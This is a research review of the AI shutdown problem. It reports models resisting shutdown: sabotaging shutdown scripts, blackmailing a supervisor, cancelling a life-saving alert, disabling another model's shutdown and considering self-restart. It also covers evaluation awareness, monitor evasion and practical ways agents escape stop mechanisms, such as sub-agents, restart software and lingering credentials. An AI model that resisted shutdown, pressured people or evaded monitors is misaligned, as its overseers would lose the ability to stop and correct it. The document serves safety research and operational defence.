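Thornley's shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He does not assume that the agent is trying to serve anyone. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Under it, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

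Five of the theorem's six conditions require little more than coherence. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. It looks at least one step ahead. It prefers a higher chance of the prospect it likes more, and it does not care how probability is divided between prospects it rates equally.

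The most important condition is that the agent is indifferent to tampering, meaning that it rates two courses of events equally if they differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the shutdown button. The setting also matters, because the agent loses nothing by tampering and cannot leave the decision to a person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the lack of an option to defer as standard in work on the shutdown problem, and recasts the problem as a game in which the machine assists a human.

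An agent with no preference about the button would escape the first theorem, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that such agents would be of little use. Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer, whether it runs for a short time or a long one. If each run can yield from zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In at least 30, it prefers one run to the other and therefore cares whether anyone presses the button.

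Thornley's third theorem drops the assumption that an agent gives up nothing by tampering. A useful agent has to be patient enough to prefer, say, 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. Thornley shows that such an agent would also give up the 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown.

Developers could try to break the indifference condition by training agents to dislike tampering. Thornley thinks this can only be part of a solution. An agent that has learned not to block a button may not have learned to avoid building a decoy button, making threats or getting another agent to block the button. The aversion might also be strong enough for every situation in training but too weak when the agent could gain much more by tampering. He wrote that nobody understood these systems well enough to rule out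 either possibility.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from training instead of coherence. They suppose that an agent learns a scoring rule that produces the right behaviour in training, and that every such rule is equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or move to states that it can revisit indefinitely. If a rule scores shutdown highest, swapping that score with the score for one of the other states produces a rule that fits the training equally well, but a sufficiently patient agent that follows the new rule will avoid shutdown. With nine such states, each rule that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that do not, so the chance that the agent has learned to favour shutdown is at most one in ten.

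### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad challenges the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that will accept shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He argues that each of the main defences of this claim needs assumptions that its supporters have not justified, but he does not try to prove the claim false.

He objects to the argument from instrumental convergence on the grounds that an agent may have many goals. If one of them is respect for people's wishes, staying on can advance some of its goals and damage others. Whether the agent resists shutdown then depends on what all its goals are and how much weight each has, which the argument doesn't specify. The argument is weaker still in the case of catastrophe, which would ruin most things that an agent might care about. Expecting resistance even then requires assuming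 that the agent places no value on human welfare, or that something else can outweigh it.

Thorstad's reply to Thornley begins with a dog that has picked up something foul on a walk. The dog would prefer to eat it, but drops it when asked, because the request changes its preference. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that has received no request. A request may change what the agent believes, because people rarely demand a shutdown without a reason, and an urgent demand is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish tampering with a button from tampering with it after being asked to stop, so the indifference condition no longer holds.

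He finds Krakovna and Kramar's assumption about equally likely rules implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake, and current models also apply much of what they learn to unfamiliar cases. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the one-in-ten calculation. Whether it makes shutdown more likely depends on what the model learned, because a habit of finishing tasks despite obstacles can carry over to new situations just as well as a habit of honouring requests to stop.

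Nobody seems to have published a reply to Thorstad yet, but the older papers contain parts of one. Thorstad's answer to Thornley works only if the agent cares about people's wishes and treats a request as good evidence. The Off-Switch Game shows that the second condition fails when the agent is overconfident or has a low opinion of whoever is asking. The first condition is open to Thornley's doubts about training an aversion to tampering, which apply equally to training respect for requests. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent is still far from being so indifferent that it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

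Much of the disagreement is about what training produces by default. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad describes asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that models understand what people mean by such instructions, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do with a real opportunity, because Soares and colleagues allow for an agent that understands its programmers' intentions perfectly and is not motivated by them.

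Correction can fail long before anything catastrophic happens, and Thorstad's objections are weaker for these earlier failures. He expects critics to accept that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, and experiments on current models support this view. His argument about requests may even be weakest in ordinary cases, because a routine instruction to halt an invoice run gives an agent very little information to weigh against an unfinished job, whereas an emphatic warning of disaster gives it a powerful reason to stop.

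### The safety tax

Thorstad also complains that fear of the catastrophic case has led researchers to accept a high safety tax, the performance they give up to make a system safer. His example is a method developed in 2026 by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent may prefer five facts to four in a one-hour run, but it has no preference between a one-hour run and a day-long one. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, so the second theorem does not apply to it.

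According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues tested the method on agents that collect coins in a small grid and can lengthen the game by stepping on a button. The trained agents collected nearly as many coins as each game length allowed, and chose between lengths almost at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that the short game offers one coin and the long game 100. An ordinary agent would lengthen the game and collect 100. The trained agent would lengthen it half the time and average 50.5. It would still get the top score for usefulness, because the measure compares its result only with the best possible in a game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

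The example probably exaggerates how much the training reduces the agent's performance. The agent gives up only the coins it could get by postponing its own shutdown, and the whole point of the training is to make it indifferent to doing so. An operator who wants those coins can leave the agent running. The loss would be harder to justify for an agent that has to keep itself running to do its job, such as a delivery robot that must recharge its battery.

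Other proposals have drawbacks too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less certain than the evidence warranted gave it more reason to defer but reduced what it achieved, and its performance fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses a more extreme case, an earlier design in which every state except shutdown carries a negative reward. That agent shuts itself down at the first opportunity, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

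Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, see some merit in agents that want to shut down, because one that learned to escape human control would then switch itself off. They consider the objection that such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down, but do not find it very serious.

Developers also have a motive to avoid corrigible designs if those designs are less useful. Thornley warns that if researchers can only make agents that are easy to shut down but not useful, developers may choose to build useful agents that are hard to shut down. If a company knowingly bought the more capable but less corrigible system, the fault would lie in both the model and the company's incentives.

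### A working button and someone to press it

In Armstrong's 2010 scenario, someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, "ready at the slightest hint of defection". Later models also assume an attentive person. In Thornley's setting, people have total control of the button unless the agent interferes, and the agent shuts down immediately when they press it. His theorems concern whether the system defeats the stop mechanism. They assume that the mechanism works and don't cover whether anyone decides to use it in time.

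In the Off-Switch Game, the human decides whether to allow an action based on its value to her. If an operator profits from an agent that harms strangers, the harmful action is valuable to that operator, so a perfectly deferential robot will propose it, receive permission and carry it out. Some operators also have reasons to keep a system running after they know it is faulty.

An agent's obedience also doesn't guarantee a shutdown. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) use separate variables for the agent's decision to obey and for whether the system and any subagents have actually shut down. Deciding what should count as shutdown can also be difficult. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it has begun to construct a building. Stopping all its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the structure down would require parts of the agent to stay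 active for hours or days.

Their condition about broken safety measures comes closest to addressing the operator's side of the problem, because a system that met it would tell the company when the stop command had failed. The company would still need someone to read the warning and pay for the repair. Thornley and Thorstad both set that condition aside to focus on shutdown itself.

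## Experiments on models that avoid shutdown

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models resist shutdown. Their results vary greatly with the wording of the instructions and with what each group counted as resistance.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test of whether models avoid shutdown. They asked each of thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, they told the model that the next time it ran the command, a script would start that would shut it down. According to Thorstad, they counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

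OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* gives the same 72 per cent for Grok 4, down from 92.6 per cent without the instruction.

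Companies usually put standing rules in the system prompt, a text that models are supposed to rank above anything a user types. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, reports that most models became more likely to resist when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to allow shutdown there. Grok 4's rate of resistance rose to 97 per cent, according to News Ghana. This is awkward for operators, because the system prompt is where they would naturally tell an agent to accept shutdown.

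### What clearer instructions changed

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar test to find out why models resisted. They used a stricter measure, under which a model complied only if it immediately ran the shutdown command. Pausing to save its answers counted as a failure.

With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the researchers warned it in advance that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, the figure rose to 84 per cent. It reached 100 per cent when they also stated that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and told the model to keep running the command. They added the second instruction because the model had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, apparently in an attempt to comply. The same wording worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and still worked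 when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

The models also complied in every run where the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths problems, even without the clearer wording. In a third of the original runs where Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle.

The results differ partly because the two teams gave the models different instructions. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the DeepMind team's own when that team tried them in its test.

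### Blackmail to prevent a shutdown

In a study for Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models access to the email of a fictional company. The messages showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Perez gives rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version, which the researchers called "extremely contrived", most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

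The researchers deliberately left the models few options. According to Fortune (2025), they wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would blackmail anyone. The experiments do show that a model can try to prevent a shutdown without touching the stop mechanism, by pressuring the person who decides whether to use it.

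Anthropic has since changed its safety training, and its *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. That is good evidence that training can remove the behaviour from a familiar test, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. In an audit using other simulated deployments, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised the test in some runs and could not confidently rule out subtler forms of recognition in the rest.

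### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests seven newer models by turning recorded work sessions into shutdown tests. Each test cuts a session off, inserts a request to stop, and records the model's next response. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the surrounding software to check whether the request carries the trusted operator's digital signature.

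The team, which includes Thornley, ran 63,000 tests on three kinds of work. The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on software repairs, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions from real developers. This test was much easier than the one in Schlatter's study, because the models received an explicit request to stop and had no shutdown script to tamper with, so the figures do not show that models have improved since then.

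The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In a third test, also without the check, they planted a stop request in files or data that the agent was reading, so the right response was to keep working. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
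|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If a model can't check who sent a request, making it hard for an impostor to stop may also make it hard for its operator to stop. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of both kinds. Obeying too readily can do damage, as with an agent Perez describes that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. So refusing an unverified request to stop is not clear evidence of a fault in the model.

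A refusal to stop is harder to excuse once the software has confirmed that the request is genuine, as it had in about 61 per cent of the failures in the developers' sessions. Some of these may be procedural mistakes, since in 18.5 per cent of the failures that the researchers could classify in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored thirteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tendencies related to avoiding shutdown. Scores for self-preservation were intermediate and varied considerably between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation, including whether somebody was monitoring them, but only 0.21 for sabotaging the means of control. In three Qwen models, switching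 on extended reasoning raised the scores for misaligned motives, which include self-preservation, by 18 to 33 per cent.

Resistance to shutdown seems less common in more ordinary settings. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16 per cent. He notes that nobody knows the rate in actual deployments.

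凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an internal OpenAI model that was assisting a researcher when it learned from a workplace chat that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered setting up an external job to restart itself, but dropped the idea, saved notes for a handover and warned the researcher about the interruption. It also asked for a missing access key and, once it had the key, completed the move to the new environment on its own. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this did not amount to misalignment, but that a model's preparations for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

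### Survival, unfinished work or unclear instructions

Some observers attribute shutdown resistance to a drive to survive. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models in Palisade's tests resisted more often when the researchers told them they would never run again. This result fits a survival drive, but it fits a drive to complete the task equally well, because a model that never runs again cannot finish its task. The DeepMind result, in which models complied even when they expected to be wiped, is evidence against a strong survival drive, but not against a weak one that clear instructions can override.

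Unfinished work explains more of the evidence. The title of Schlatter's paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, doesn't mention survival, and the DeepMind team found full compliance once the task was complete. Biyani and colleagues also classified the reasons models gave for carrying on. The model said it was putting the task first in 22 per cent of failures on command-line tasks and 26 per cent of those in the developers' sessions. One request told the agent that it had used 95 per cent of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and must terminate immediately. Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The reasons models gave may not be the real causes, and in about half the failures on software repairs the model gave no reason.

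The DeepMind team preferred a third explanation, ambiguous instructions, which is compatible with a drive to finish the task. If a model has two conflicting instructions and no ranking between them, ambiguity explains why it might follow either one, and a tendency to finish what it has started explains why it so often chooses the task. Ambiguity also cannot explain every failure. One of the requests in *ShutdownMod* was to stop now and not continue with the task, yet Qwen 3.8 27B failed to obey it in 18.2 per cent of tests on the developers' sessions. The model could hardly have misunderstood that request, though it may sometimes have doubted who sent it.

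The blackmail results are also hard to attribute to ambiguity. The essay *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* tries to, but acknowledges that models continued to blackmail people after Anthropic added explicit safety warnings to the prompts.

A drive to finish the task also does not easily explain why models protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of good interactions. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts had not stressed the importance of completing a task. The model's own survival was not at stake, so self-preservation does not fit well either.

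A better test of self-preservation would change only whose survival is at stake. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues that does roughly this. A model decides whether to replace one piece of software with another, sometimes as the software in use and sometimes as the possible replacement. If it invents drawbacks to switching in the first role and dismisses equivalent drawbacks in the second, the researchers infer a bias towards self-preservation. By contrast, Huang and colleagues define self-preservation as protecting one's own continuity to complete an objective, so their scores cannot separate survival as a goal from finishing the task.

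Which explanation is right matters in practice to an operator. If an agent resists only to finish its work, the operator can wait, cancel the task or change its priority. Cancelling seems to help, since a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task produced the lowest failure rate in all three of *ShutdownMod*'s main datasets. An agent that valued its own survival might resist even when it had nothing left to do.

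### Thorstad's reservations

Thorstad accepts that Schlatter's study provides some evidence of shutdown resistance, but gives four reasons not to conclude that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. The first is that nothing in the study's task could have caused significant harm. This objection also applies to most of the newer tests. The emergency-alert scenario did involve a simulated death, but it is too artificial to support a confident prediction about a real emergency.

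His objection that this was a single study of a single task is weaker now that researchers have found that models sometimes fail to stop in several kinds of software work. Those tests still cover only software engineering, and they measure behavior milder than disabling a shutdown script.

Thorstad also observes that Grok 4 accounted for most of the problem, and that the results for the other twelve models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. The low overall rates of resistance in *ShutdownMod* partly support him. But Grok 4.6 was among the more compliant models in that study, and the highest rates came from Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. No model complied fully in all three kinds of work. The problem therefore extends beyond one developer, even if it is severe in only a few models.

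His last reservation is that clearer instructions removed the effect in the DeepMind follow-up. The best reply is that the DeepMind researchers could read the model's reasoning, revise their wording and run the same test again. An operator cannot test every situation this way, and the researchers did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Thornley's doubt about training also applies to instructions, since a ban on resisting one shutdown command may leave other ways to avoid shutdown. However, a general rule, such as a ban on anything the operator would object to if fully informed, could cover many of these at once. More capable models may also interpret such a rule more reliably, but none of these experiments tests a rule that broad.

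### Whether the stop mechanism was within the model's reach

In Schlatter's study, the model had access to the stop mechanism. Biyani and colleagues cite the study as an example of putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where agents can tamper with it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise describes test environments that contained an explicit shutdown mechanism. The researchers had to make tampering possible in order to observe it.

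The arrangement limits what the results can show about real operators. A rate of 90 per cent measures how often a model got past a stop mechanism left in its workspace, not how often its operator would fail to stop it. When a model got past the script, the researchers could still close the test environment or stop sending the model requests. Perez points out that a model acts only through other software, so an operator can cut the agent off there, for instance by revoking a password or closing a connection, whatever the model produces. He concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

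The failure also depended on the model. Under the same arrangement and instruction to comply, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 72 per cent of runs and GPT-5 in none, so replacing Grok 4 with GPT-5 would have removed the failure. Moving the mechanism out of the model's reach would presumably have removed it too, although the researchers did not test this. The study therefore shows that the models differ, but not whether the model or the placement of the mechanism contributed more to the failure.

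Moving the shutdown mechanism out of the model's reach would not have helped in the blackmail scenario, because the model threatened the supervisor rather than disabling the switch. To do this, it needed access to the company's email. An operator could have limited that access, but an email assistant cannot do its job without it.

Two of the newer studies did vary something an operator controls. In *ShutdownMod*, giving Qwen 3.8 27B a way to verify requests cut its failures on command-line tasks from 47.5 to 11.7 per cent. Switching to GPT-5.6 Sol without the check would have cut them to 3.7 per cent, and switching with the check to 0.3 per cent. Either change alone removes most of the failures. But the check's value depends on both the model and the kind of work. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it cut failures on software repairs from 16.0 to 3.6 per cent but brought no improvement on command-line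 tasks.

Huang and colleagues compared training with monitoring in simulations where an agent failed if it completed a harmful objective unnoticed by a second model acting as monitor. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32 per cent of cases. Further training aimed at its known weaknesses reduced this to 25 per cent, telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced it to 30, and doing both reduced it to 22. Training helped more here, but the change to monitoring was modest. Some of the failures also reflect obedience. In one published example, the agent had standing instructions to keep an unauthorised copy of malicious code, so whoever wrote them was at least partly responsible.

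These experiments don't measure an operator's willingness to stop a system. The researchers decide in advance when to request a shutdown and lose nothing by doing so. A company that halts a working agent may lose a day's orders, and testing the model cannot show how long the company's managers would hesitate.

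## Stop mechanisms, logs and copies

Correction can fail even when an agent would stop on request and its operator wants to stop it. The operator may not know where the agent is running, or part of the agent's work may continue after the operator halts it.

### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Oliver Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after British foreign-policy officials asked him that question. He sets aside whether a system would have a motive to resist and lists six properties that make any system harder to switch off: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Enough of any one of them can make a system very hard to stop.

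A system's robustness comes from its designers. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious flaw, so they add spare machines and error checks, and some plan for someone pulling out the power cable. Anyone trying to shut the system down then has to find and switch off the spare machines too. Sourbut sees no clear remedy, but inside a single company an up-to-date list of the machines an agent runs on would solve much of the problem.

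A system has rapidity if it does so much so quickly that people cannot react in time, even if they have every means of stopping it. This depends partly on the model's speed, but the deployment determines how much the agent can do before anyone looks. If the invoice agent pays each bill as it arrives, the money may be gone within minutes, whereas a single batch submitted at five o'clock gives a clerk all day to find the forged notice. Sourbut thinks faster shutdown mechanisms would help only a little, but his main example is AI that accelerates its own improvement. Speed limits are practical for ordinary agents.

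Dependence arises in deployment, as other work comes to rely on a system, and it gives people a motive to leave the system on.

Imperceptibility comes mainly from the model. Researchers cannot reliably read a network's goals from its weights, and Sourbut adds that watching its behaviour from outside can never provide a general guarantee. Deployment also contributes, because several systems together may cause harm that none would cause alone.

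Defence means the ability to deter or defeat a shutdown attempt, for instance by hacking or propaganda. A model may acquire such abilities in training, but people can also give it the means, most obviously by putting it in charge of weapons.

Expansionism covers replication and other kinds of growth. If a system's copies doubled every hour, one copy would become 1,024 in ten hours, so the growth might look negligible until it was very hard to contain. Models are digital files, so they are easy to copy, and people may copy a system even if it has no tendency to replicate itself.

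Sourbut says that designers have an incentive to build in robustness and, more or less, rapidity and dependence. A system would have its own incentive to develop the other three properties, which he expects mostly from systems that understand their own situation. This division is based on who would benefit from a property, and the beneficiary is not always the source. For example, poor record-keeping alone can make a company's agent imperceptible.

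### How an operator halts a hosted agent

A typical hosted agent is a program that runs on a company's server, uses a model on a provider's machines, and reaches other services with passwords or digital keys. People can interrupt it in four places.

| Step | What it stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | The program that turns the model's outputs into actions | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and requests that other systems have already accepted |
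| Revoke its credentials | New access to services that check them | The program itself, sessions already open and services that rely on an earlier check |
| Cut its network access | Contact with outside services and with a model hosted elsewhere | Work on local files, and any model on the same machine |
| Withdraw the model at the provider | Further outputs from that model | The program, its credentials and any other model it can use |

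Most people would take switching an agent off to mean ending its process. But some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and operators can't always see them, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that Australian, American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies issued jointly in May 2026. A sub-agent with its own process can continue after the original agent stops. Engineers also often install software that restarts a program whenever it stops. This is sensible for a website, but somebody has to disable the software before trying to halt an agent.

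An AI agent product may not offer a precise way to stop the agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that on some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Users of some browser agents, including Perplexity's Comet, cannot easily intervene after sending a request and have to wait for the agent to finish.

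Revoking a credential removes only the access it grants, and an agent may have several kinds, such as keys for online services, keys for logging in to other machines, and sessions that are already open. Some systems also check an agent's permissions only at startup. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that could still use sensitive account functions because of the approval it received at startup, even after an attacker had compromised a component connected to it. If an operator revoked the agent's permission, the change would likewise have no effect until the system checked again.

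If several agents share a key, revoking it stops all of them. The joint guidance therefore recommends a separate identity for each agent and credentials that expire when the job is done. The UK's NCSC gave similar advice in August 2026, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. If a key lasts 15 minutes and nothing renews it, even an agent that nobody can find will lose that access within 15 minutes. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends such time limits so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

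The NCSC ranks network restrictions on a four-level scale. Turner says the scale runs from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model. An agent at the strictest level can do much less harm to outsiders, but cutting its outside connection would no longer halt it, because the model runs locally. The operator therefore also needs a way to stop the machine that runs the model.

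Withdrawing the model is the broadest of the four steps. A provider can refuse every request for a model, or every request from one customer, but it may not be able to single out one faulty agent. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to group the separate requests it receives from customers' software into sessions of one agent's activity. Withdrawing a model from everyone would also interrupt workflows that have nothing wrong with them. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that such workflows "could be disrupted overnight". Withdrawal might not stop the faulty agent, either. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let users choose between models from different providers, and a program set up to switch automatically would carry on with another model.

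Ending the agent's process first may destroy anything the agent held in memory but had not yet logged. If there is time, it is better to isolate the agent, copy its records and then end the process.

Some experts consider an AI kill switch close to impossible. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, told IT Brew that it would be like shutting down the internet globally. The Indian Express (2026) reports that most experts think kill switches are impractical, though it cites no survey, and adds that AI services run in many data centres with backup systems. These objections apply to a switch for all AI or for a developer's entire service. A retailer can halt its own purchasing agent much more easily by ending the process, revoking the keys and cutting the connection, none of which requires locating the data centres.

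The Indian Express also warns that hackers could take over a kill switch. This risk applies to small switches as well as large ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend digital signatures for authorised commands, which would make a forged stop request easier to reject.

### What a log has to record

After halting the invoice agent, the company has to find out what the agent did. Besides recording that a payment was sent and when, the log has to show which agent sent it, which document the agent relied on, which model version and instructions it was using, and whether a person or another agent had given it the job. To repair the damage, the company also needs the supplier's old bank details and the bank's reference number for each payment. If the log includes the old details, a clerk can correct the supplier's record without a full restore.

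If three agents use the same account, an action in the log can be traced to the account but not to a particular agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, keeping a registry of these identities and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. Any agent missing from the registry should have no access.

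Separate identities do not help much if the records are fragmented. In one example from the joint guidance, several agents divide the work of planning, retrieving information and approving a payment, and the payment turns out to be wrong. Each agent had access only to its own part, so nobody can easily tell where the mistake began. The agencies recommend a single log of all exchanges between agents. They admit that long chains of reasoning would fill such a log with huge, repetitive records in which the important line is hard to find. Tools may also act outside the system that the operator monitors, and then the log may show the agent's request but not what the tool did.

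A complete log can still mislead investigators. The agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to contracts and payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to it and uses the agent's privileges to approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because the agent did approve the payments, and this delays detection. An investigator would need a record of what prompted each approval as well as who made it.

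An agent can also destroy evidence even if it has no tendency to conceal its actions. In another of the agencies' examples, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A more cautious model might have flagged the request. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them, which are remedies that work with any model. The NCSC likewise advises making logs immutable where possible.

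Outsiders often have no log. If an agent damages someone else's website, the owner has to work out whose agent it was before asking anyone to stop it. Only seven of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index publish the stable names and network addresses that would let a website recognise them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each request that a website can check against a published key. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for third parties to attribute, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages.

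### Why a backup does not undo a payment

A backup restores only the operator's own records. Suppose the company restores its accounts to the evening before the forged notice arrived. The accounts now show four unpaid invoices, but the bank has already paid them. The stranger keeps the money, and if the company restarts the agent without correcting the accounts, the agent may pay the same invoices again. So restoring a backup can make matters worse unless a separate record of outside transactions survives.

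Returning an agent to "known-good" behaviour, as the joint guidance recommends, does not undo its past actions either. The agencies want a person to approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled more than half of the tools that change anything as irreversible, whereas Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent of 998,481 tool calls appeared to be irreversible. The two figures are compatible, because a tool that can do something irreversible may do so rarely, and Anthropic's sample contains many routine file edits by programming agents. At Anthropic's rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions. The 0.8 per cent figure is approximate because the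 company's own model, Claude, classified the calls, often without seeing what happened afterwards. Still, it suggests that operators could require approval for irreversible actions without interrupting most of an agent's work, provided they can identify those actions in advance.

### Copies and open weights

When a provider hosts a model, every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can stop answering. But when a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the weights and run the model without contacting the developer again. If the developer finds a dangerous fault, it can take the file off its website and publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies people already have or prevent them from making more. A licence might forbid further use, but the developer would have to find each user to enforce it.

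All model weights are files that a computer can copy, including those that developers keep secret. If a developer publishes one of two identical models and keeps the other on its own servers, only the published one cannot be recalled, so the cause is the decision to publish rather than anything in the model. Theft could also make a model impossible to recall, without any such decision, and the fault would then lie partly in the developer's security. The model's capabilities still determine how much harm the copies can do.

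Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer can prevent the problem completely by keeping them private, but can do very little about it once they are published.

Some systems built on open weights can still be corrected. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own server can switch it off without anyone's help, and can keep it on a disconnected machine, as the NCSC's strictest level requires. Publishing the weights transfers the power to stop each copy from the developer to whoever holds it. A careful company may benefit from this, but the developer can no longer cut off a careless or criminal one.

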